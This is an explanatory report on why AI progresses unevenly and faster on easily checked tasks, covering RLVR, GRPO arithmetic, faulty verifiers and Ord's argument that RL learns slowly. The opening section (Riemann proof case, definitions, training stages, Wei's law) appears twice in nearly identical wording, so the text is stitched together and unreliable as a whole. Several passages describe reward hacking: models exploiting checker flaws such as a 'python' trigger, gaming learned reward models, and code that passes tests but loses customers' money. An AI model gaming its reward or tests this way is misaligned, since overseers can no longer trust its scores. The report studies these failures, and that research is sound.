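# Verifiable and Hard-to-Verify Tasks and the Uneven Progress of AI

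## What verifiable tasks and the jagged frontier are

AI systems have improved unevenly, and their strengths do not match what people find easy or hard. A case from November 2026 shows both a strength and a weakness. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result the next day. But there is no version of the proof that a mathematician can read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*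 (Romero, 2026) reports that the Lean code runs to 17 million lines, and Alpöge dismissed an attempt at a version in ordinary mathematical prose, about 60,000 pages long, as "slop".

The case is imperfect evidence because Alpöge steered the work for months, as Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, and any person or machine might fail to explain a proof of that length clearly. Still, it fits a pattern that many researchers think they can explain. Computers can check whether a Lean proof is correct far more reliably than they can judge whether an explanation is clear.

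A *verifiable task* is one where attempts can be scored quickly, cheaply and reliably, usually by a program. A *hard-to-verify task* is one where assessing quality requires expert judgement, is expensive or takes a long time. Many writers call such tasks "non-verifiable", though verifiability is a matter of degree. The *jagged frontier* is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly. The *verifiability thesis*, which connects the two ideas, is that AI improves fastest on tasks where attempts are easy to check.

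### Why a check matters to training

The reason lies in how developers build large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the next word to check each one against. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge and makes it good at imitation.

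Later stages include *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model attempts a task, receives a score called the *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The *verifier* is whatever produces the score. It may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a person or another model.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that at the start of 2025 the laboratories were all using roughly the same recipe: pretraining, then fine-tuning on example answers, then RL from human feedback. In that last stage, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict their preferences and score the answers. During 2025 the laboratories added RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the score comes from an automatic check of correctness. Karpathy writes that models trained this way on mathematics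 and code puzzles develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as splitting a problem into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison, 2025).

For example, a model can write hundreds of solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program can compare each final answer with the correct one. Training can then favour the working that led to correct answers, without anyone having to show the model how to solve the problem. If an expert needs an hour to judge each attempt, the same procedure yields only a handful of scores a day.

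### Wei's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the best-known statement of the thesis in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). Many tasks are much easier to check than to do, which Wei calls the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes many trials to solve and almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Some tasks are about equally hard to do and to check, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Others are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

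From this Wei derives "verifier's law". The ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and five properties make a task verifiable:

- Objective truth: people agree on what counts as a good solution.
- Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
- Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
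- Continuous reward: the score can rank solutions from worse to better, where a bare pass or fail could not.

Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on problems that have all five. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A program can check any proposed packing immediately, and the smaller the outer hexagon, the better the solution.

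"Law" is too strong a word for this. Verifiability has no unit of measurement, so "proportional" can only mean "increases with". Wei also makes a much bolder claim, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and in July 2025 expected this within a few years for problems with all five properties. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of those were easy to verify. But Wei also observes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. If so, the record of solved benchmarks includes almost no hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so it cannot show that AI improves more slowly on such tasks.

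Wei also observes that people can change how checkable a task is. I think this is the more useful observation and the one that matters most later in this report.

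## What verifiable tasks and the jagged frontier are

AI systems have improved unevenly, and their strengths do not match what people find easy or hard. A case from November 2026 shows both a strength and a weakness. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result the next day. But Alpöge released no account of the proof that a mathematician can read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem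 in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the Lean code runs to 17 million lines, and Alpöge dismissed the roughly 60,000-page version in ordinary mathematical prose as "slop".

The case is ambiguous because Alpöge steered the work for months, as Marcus (2026) emphasizes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, and because a proof of that length may be too hard for any human or machine to explain clearly. Still, it fits a pattern that many researchers think they can explain. A computer can check whether a Lean proof is correct much more reliably than it can judge whether an explanation is clear.

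A *verifiable task* is one where a person, or more often a program, can score attempts quickly, cheaply and reliably. A *hard-to-verify task* is one where attempts can be judged only by experts, at high cost, or after a long delay. Many writers call these tasks "non-verifiable", though the difference is one of degree. The *jagged frontier* is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly. The *verifiability thesis*, which connects these ideas, is that AI improves fastest on tasks where attempts are easy to check.

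### Why a check matters to training

The reason lies in how developers build large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Nobody has to grade the predictions at this stage, because each one can be compared with the actual next word in the text.

Later stages of training include *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts a task, receives a score called the *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The *verifier* is whatever produces the score, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a person or another model.

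In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes that at the start of 2025 the laboratories all used roughly the same recipe: pretraining, then fine-tuning on example answers, then RL from human feedback. In that last stage, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict their preferences and score answers. During 2025 the laboratories added RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check of correctness provides the score. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, Karpathy writes that models trained this way on mathematics and code puzzles develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as splitting a problem into intermediate steps.

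For a mathematics problem, for example, the model can write hundreds of solutions, a program can check each final answer against the key, and training can then favour the reasoning that led to correct answers. No person has to show the model how to solve the problem. If an expert needs an hour to judge each attempt, the same procedure produces only a handful of scores a day.

### Wei's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the thesis its best-known form in July 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do, which Wei calls the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Some are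 harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

From this Wei derives "verifier's law". The ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that depends on five properties:

- Objective truth: people agree on what counts as a good solution.
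- Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
- Scalability: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the score can rank solutions from worse to better, where a bare pass or fail could not.

Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on problems that have all five properties. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A program can immediately test any proposed packing, and a smaller outer hexagon is better.

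Calling this a "law" overstates it. Verifiability has no unit of measurement, so "proportional" can only mean "increases with". Wei also makes a much bolder claim, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and he expected this within a few years for problems with all five properties. His evidence is that most benchmarks (standard test sets for AI) have been easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also observes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the solved benchmarks include almost no hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so they can't show that AI improves more slowly on such tasks.

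People can also make a task easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem at a glance. With good test cases, a programmer can check someone else's code without reading through it. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up marking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a name missing from the list still has to be looked up.

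### Karpathy's version and its amendment

Four months after Wei, Karpathy reached nearly the same view in *Verifiability* (2025), drawing on the history of computing. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down its rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Developers now write down an objective and use training to find a network that meets it, so the best predictor is whether an AI can practise the task. For this, Karpathy says, the environment must be *resettable*, so that a new attempt can start; *efficient*, so that the model can make many attempts; and *rewardable*, so that an automatic process can score each one.

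Wei's list does not include resetting, which matters because some tasks are easy to score but hard to repeat. A company can see at once whether a sales call ended in a sale, so scoring is fast, easy and fairly objective, but it cannot repeat the same call with the same customer a thousand times. Wei also requires agreement on what is good and a score that tracks it, while Karpathy requires only some automatic reward. According to Karpathy, AI can still improve at tasks that don't meet these conditions, but only by imitating human examples or through *transfer*, which is improvement that comes from training on other tasks.

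In April 2026 Karpathy added a second factor, describing jaggedness as "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'" in a talk published in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). Laboratories build more practice environments for work that earns money, especially code, and leave many checkable tasks alone. Karpathy's example of the resulting gaps is the question of whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Leading models might advise walking, although the car has to be there, yet the same models could restructure a program of 100,000 lines. The written summary posted with the talk includes a formula that multiplies verifiability by training attention, data coverage and economic value, but an AI model drafted it, and Karpathy did not say it on stage.

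The other example was chess, which OpenAI's GPT-4 played much better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Karpathy credits the large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI chose to add to pretraining. Chess is as checkable as a task can be, but by his account the improvement came from the data, not from practice against a score. The amendment therefore allows for a rival cause, discussed later. It also makes the thesis harder to refute, because its defenders can always explain a lagging checkable task by saying that the labs did not care about it.

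### Where the jagged frontier came from

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a study that Dell'Acqua and colleagues first released as a working paper in September 2023 and published in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting it.

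About half the consultants, 385 of them, developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these tasks well. Business students marked the answers from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.38, compared with 5.68 for those with GPT-4 and 5.86 for those who also had the introduction. On average, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it.

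The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, although the spreadsheet looked complete without them. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. Of the consultants working alone, 84.5% gave the right recommendation, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the introduction.

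The experiment tested people using an early-2023 model, not AI working alone. The consultants were free to ignore the tool, so the drop reflects misplaced trust as well as GPT-4's weakness. The researchers chose one task because it was beyond GPT-4, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

The study also did not test anything about verification, which the published paper mentions only in a closing discussion that quotes Karpathy. Its results are the opposite of what the thesis would predict, because GPT-4 improved people's work on the tasks that needed human graders and worsened it on the one task with a single right answer. GPT-4 came out well before RLVR became a standard stage of training, so this is not a serious objection to the thesis, but it does mean that AI was jagged before the cause the thesis proposes could have had much effect.

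Later work has tried to measure this unevenness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to people, whose abilities are also uneven, so a model with the same peaks and valleys as the human population would count as smooth. Morris and colleagues convert each of a model's scores into its distance from the human average, then calculate how widely those distances vary across tasks. In a worked example with two benchmarks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts in competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have fixed answers that a program can check, so checkability alone cannot account for that gap. Morris and colleagues suggest that RLVR may make models more jagged, but they leave that for others to measure.

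### A scale of checkability

A task can be easy to check in some ways and hard in others. The table gives separate, rough entries for how long a check takes, how much it costs, how reliable it is, and how long one must wait before there is anything to check.

| Task | Time per check | Cost per check | Reliability | Wait for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Under a second | Almost nothing | Complete | None |
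| Proof in Lean | Seconds to hours | Computing time | Very high for correctness | None |
| Program with a test suite | Seconds to minutes | Computing time | As good as the tests | None for the tests; months for some faults |
| Facts in an essay | Hours | A careful reader's time | Fairly high | None |
| Product idea | Minutes per grader | Several graders' pay | Moderate | None for opinions; months for sales |
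| New diet | Months of analysis | A large trial | Moderate | Years |

Reliability is the easiest of these to overlook. Karpathy describes a coding agent that credited customers' purchases by matching the email address on the payment to the one on the login. Wei's layperson would have approved the site because it works for anyone who tests it with a single address, but a customer who used two might lose the money.

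In the consultant experiment, the brand recommendations were marked right or wrong, and graders who did not know the right answer also scored how coherent and persuasive they were. Those scores rose from 5.86 without AI to 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 with GPT-4 and the added introduction, while the share of correct answers fell. A developer who used the coherence score as a reward would have given the highest average reward to the group that was wrong most often. Raising the score without doing the task as intended is called *reward hacking*, and it is more likely when the verifier measures only part of what matters.

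Karpathy thinks that almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, by using a panel of AI models as judges. The shoe tasks offer some support. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and it gave much higher scores than the business students did, averaging 7.10 for the consultants who worked without AI. But it found nearly the same advantage for consultants with AI, 1.2 to 1.3 points compared with 1.3 to 1.5 in the students' grades. This shows agreement about group averages, whereas training needs a judge that can tell individual answers apart.

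### Three claims in one thesis

People who invoke the verifiability thesis usually assert three things together, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The most modest claim is that AI improves faster at checkable tasks than at hard-to-verify ones. Testing this claim about trends requires measurements of AI performance on hard-to-verify work that are good enough to compare with benchmark results.

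A stronger claim is that checkability causes the difference. Checkable domains also tend to be digital, rich in data and valuable to AI labs, and any of these could produce the same trend. If the causal claim is right, building a good verifier for a neglected domain should speed up progress there, which the trend alone does not imply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, drew an alarming version of this inference from the Riemann proof. In a remark quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI itself.

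The remaining claim is that the gap will last. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to endure, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might remove its own weaknesses. In their two-benchmark example, the next Gemini model was less uneven, and the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Karpathy complains that models write bloated and awkward code because nothing in their training rewards elegance, but he sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this and says the laboratories just haven't done it yet.

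## Theory: how a checkable reward trains a model

The claim that checkability causes fast progress rests on a training procedure simple enough to work through by hand. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents an unusually clean case. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it on mathematics, code and logic problems that a program could score, without showing it any example solutions. The resulting model is called DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

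### One training step

At each training step, DeepSeek took 32 questions and had the model write 16 attempts at each. A program then scored all 512 attempts. In mathematics, it compared the final answer with an answer key, and in programming, it ran the code against test cases. The model also earned credit for using the required format, but nothing scored its reasoning.

The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), turns each score into an *advantage*, which measures how an attempt did compared with the other attempts at the same question:

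$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward across all attempts at that question, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures how widely they vary.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It also limits how much one update can change the model, and applies a small penalty if the model drifts far from a reference copy. The updated model then attempts the next batch of questions.

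This is a crude way to assign credit, because every *token* (a word or fragment of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage. The update therefore also reinforces a false step in an attempt that happened to reach the right answer. The method works because, over many attempts, good steps turn up more often in the correct ones. The exact formula matters less. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got similar results whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by that of the whole batch, or didn't divide at all.

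DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, scoring about 5.3 million attempts in total. An expert working full-time and marking one attempt an hour would need more than 2,600 years to score that many. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

If the eight attempts in the example were all right or all wrong, each attempt's reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

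Failing every time is the bigger problem, because it happens on the tasks developers most want the model to learn. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time. Even a perfect verifier is no use for training until the model sometimes succeeds. For example, Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a model that never produced a valid proof would score zero on every attempt.

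The learning signal is strongest when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its rewards is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the learning signal that is proportional to this variance. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO mathematically and find that, with a perfect verifier, the speed of improvement falls even more steeply, in proportion to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. A model that succeeds 10% of the time then improves about a fifth as fast as one that succeeds half the time, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time improves less than a hundredth as fast. A model with no chance of success does not improve at all, which is one reason researchers dispute whether RL adds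 new abilities or only strengthens those a model already has.

Developers choose their training tasks accordingly. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Ignorance or Incompetence?* that they routinely discard tasks that a model always fails or always passes. Long professional tasks are hard to keep between these extremes if the reward requires everything to be right. A model that meets each of 20 independent requirements 80% of the time will meet all of them only about 1% of the time. Partial credit helps, which is why Wei's list of properties includes a score that can rank solutions from worse to better.

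### What a faulty verifier does

Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts are right, and the checker accepts 95% of right attempts but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 95 of the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 68% of the rewarded attempts are right. If the checker instead accepts 20% of wrong attempts, it rewards 180 of them, and the share falls to 35%. When most attempts are wrong, as they are on hard tasks, accepting even a small percentage of them means that many of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

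It would be natural to conclude that the second checker teaches the model to be wrong. But a right attempt still has a 95% chance of a reward and a wrong one only 20%, so right attempts come out above the group average and wrong ones below it. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning depends on the difference between those two rates, known as Youden's index:

$$J = \text{share of right attempts accepted} - \text{share of wrong attempts accepted}$$

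The model improves when $J$ is above zero, drifts when $J$ is zero, and gets worse when $J$ is below zero. The table applies their formula to a model that is right 10% of the time.

| Checker | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Rewarded attempts that are right | Initial learning speed, compared with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Slightly faulty | 95% | 5% | 68% | 78% |
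| Lenient | 95% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model on Python problems and corrupting its scores. Accuracy on unseen problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

In theory, random errors only slow training down. In practice, training budgets are limited, and errors harm some models much more than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark. It reached 75.9% with no rewards reversed. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

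The calculation also assumes that the checker's errors are random, but many are not. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". The model trained with it had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because the model gained too little from using it. A checker's average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to whether it is safe to train against. Whether the model can find a reliable way to trigger the errors matters more, because that is how reward hacking arises.

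Checkers vary widely in accuracy in practice. Gupta and Joshi found that on one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. That gives a $J$ of about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge, in a subject where right and wrong are unusually clear. Software tests tend to err by being too lenient. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with real test suites of this kind and found that wrong solutions did not become more common, which is what the theory predicts for a positive $J$. But in one run, close to half of the reward that the tests gave too leniently went to real bugs, which were concentrated in particular tasks and so did not show in the average.

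A verifier can also become less accurate during training, even if it doesn't change, because the model's mistakes become harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Even if it accepted every right answer, its $J$ on the strong model's answers would be at most 0.17. For hard-to-verify tasks, this may be a more serious problem than the initial error rate, because a judge that is accurate enough when training starts may not stay accurate enough as the model improves.

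### What delay does

Even a reliable check is of limited use if it comes late. A developer can fit about 52,500 successive rounds of training into a year if each round waits ten minutes for its scores, but only two if each waits six months. DeepSeek's 10,400 steps would take 72 days of waiting at ten minutes per step and 5,200 years at six months per step.

Running many checks at once doesn't solve this. A company could test a thousand business plans in parallel and have a thousand scores in six months, but all the plans would come from the model it had at the start. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, gives some evidence that it matters whether a model learns from its current attempts or from old ones. DeepSeek trained one model on correct solutions collected once, from the starting model, and another on correct solutions that the model produced as it learned. The two did about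 equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later, when its attempts no longer resembled those of the starting model.

Training can work with slightly outdated scores. Khatri and colleagues let updates continue while the model was still writing attempts, and got the best results when the updates ran up to eight steps ahead. If each check took six months, the same eight-step lead would allow about 16 updates a year.

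The usual solution to a slow check is to replace it with a faster one that predicts its result, such as a panel's opinion of a product instead of its sales. This reduces the delay but introduces error, so the calculations in the previous section apply to the panel.

### When the score is an estimate of human preference

RL from human feedback makes this kind of exchange, because its reward model stands in for the people whose preferences it predicts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the statistics. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and the standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

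$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two numbers are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 3 makes it 95%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the numbers that make people's recorded choices most probable.

Because only differences in reward affect the choices, the data can show that one answer is better than another but not that either is correct. The reward model must also estimate rewards for answers unlike any that people compared, and RL pushes the language model towards those answers if they score well. The language model may then exploit errors in the reward model without giving better answers. To limit this, developers lower the reward as the language model moves further from its starting point. This penalty reduces the effect of errors in the reward model, but it also restricts how much the language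 model can learn.

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack them in large training runs. It did use one for general helpfulness in DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed R1-Zero, but trained it on preferences from another DeepSeek model rather than from people. DeepSeek used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of RL, because longer training risked reward hacking. It trained R1-Zero against rules for 10,400 steps. That run also penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy, but DeepSeek replaced the copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could keep changing. The two runs had different aims, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of the benefit of a hard check is that developers can train against it for longer.

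### How RLVR arose and spread

Researchers trained models against answer keys before the method was called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards." The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented recipe for training language models. The recipe keeps the objective of RL from human feedback but replaces the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for any other. Half of the about 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems, and the other half were instructions with constraints that a program could check.

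Tulu 3 used an older RL algorithm than GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* had introduced in February 2024 using scores from a learned reward model. In January 2025, R1-Zero combined GRPO with rule-based rewards at a much larger scale. Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular.

By October 2026, they write, RLVR was used to train most open reasoning models, and developers were extending it to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where a model often grades attempts against a written list of criteria. Tian and colleagues describe it as also central to training agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. They show that a designer can create checkable professional tasks by inventing private rules, such as a threshold or a table of conventions, that determine the right answer in advance. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of its attempts with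 the document containing the rules and none without it. Tian and colleagues did not train a model on these tasks, so it is still unknown whether practice on invented rules would make an agent better at real professional work.

### Ord's argument that RL learns slowly

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks this way of learning is very inefficient. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he compares how much information a model can receive in each stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text whether its prediction was right. Ord estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits of information at first and about 3 for most of training. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit from an entire attempt, and only when it succeeds half the time. At a 10% success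 rate, the figure is 0.47 bits.

An attempt at a hard reasoning problem in 2025 took more than 10,000 tokens, and Ord guesses that a software task of an hour or two took about a million. RL therefore supplied less than one bit of information per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. Ord estimates that this is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less than pretraining supplies with the same amount of computing. Longer tasks lower the rate further. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman's remark that one bit of learning per month, as with month-long projects, is a slow way to make progress.

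Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful to know, while much of what a model learns in pretraining is the exact wording of unimportant web pages. R1-Zero, for example, improved its accuracy on the AIME fivefold during training on 5.3 million right-or-wrong verdicts, which contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

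Ord also suggests that RL can greatly improve a model at the tasks it practises but teaches it little about anything else, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had aimed at. If so, moving resources from pretraining to RL would make AI's abilities more uneven even if the quality of the checks stayed the same. Determining how far practice carries over to other tasks requires experiments, because counting bits cannot settle it.

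In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord estimates how much a model improves with more RL, using charts that OpenAI released with its first reasoning models. Letting a model think for 100 times as long typically raised its benchmark score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, which implies that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. Drawing also on other researchers' estimates, Ord calculates that an improvement on the scale of GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL.

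The early gains from RL took little extra compute because RL started out so small. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so a tenfold increase in RL would have raised the total by only about a third. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, each further tenfold increase multiplies the total several times over. Ord thought in late 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point, and that they could scale RL by perhaps another factor of 10 or 100 before further growth required large increases in total compute.

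### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts much of this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) but finds the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. The figure comes from a few points on charts whose details OpenAI kept private, and better training methods can change the slope. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, so a model that has to think for a long time is expensive only at first.

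The best public data on slopes come from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on RL experiments. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as computing increases:

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $R_C$ the rate after an amount of computing $C$. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours closely predicted the second half. The training recipe affected both the slope and the ceiling. Calculating one layer of the network at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

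This supports Ord's critics, because it means OpenAI's early charts show the slope of an early recipe and not a fixed property of RL. But it also partly supports Ord, since extra computing eventually stops helping for a given model and set of tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the curves predict less reliably for some training tasks and test topics than for others.

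Another objection, which a critic raised in the online discussion of the essay *How well does RL scale?* (2025), is that the information argument can't explain the poor scaling. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, the curve would start further to the right but rise just as steeply. For the slope to be shallower, RL must become less efficient as it goes on. Ord agreed and suggested that a possible cause is the growing length of attempts. R1-Zero's grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over roughly 8,000 steps. If attempts keep lengthening at a steady rate, 100 times the computing allows only ten times as many steps. The critic still expected RL to scale worse than pretraining, though by much less than Ord had estimated.

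Some participants also objected that longer thinking cannot replace RL, because RL lets models do tasks that they previously could not do however long they thought. Epoch AI agrees. This seems to be the strongest reply, because the comparison of slopes covers only tasks that models can do with either method.

Ord's argument is mostly about whether progress from RL can continue at the same pace, and it gives hard-to-verify tasks no advantage. Training with long attempts and sparse scores takes a lot of compute even when a program does the checking. When the check is also slow or unreliable, each attempt takes more time or compute and its score contains less information.

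## Theory: checking while working, and when checking is hard

A check is also useful after training. A model that can test its own work can discard what fails and try again. Training R1-Zero took millions of checks, but a model may need to run the tests only a few dozen times while writing a program, so a ten-minute check that would be slow for training is fast enough for that.

AI could be better at checkable tasks because it was trained on them and its attempts were scored, or because it can detect its mistakes while it works. The second explanation would hold even if no developer had ever trained a model on such tasks.

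### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and a perfect check recognises a right answer. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of 5% of succeeding, the chance that 60 attempts all fail is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%, so at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. Reaching 95% takes roughly $3/p$ attempts, or about 300 for a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts.

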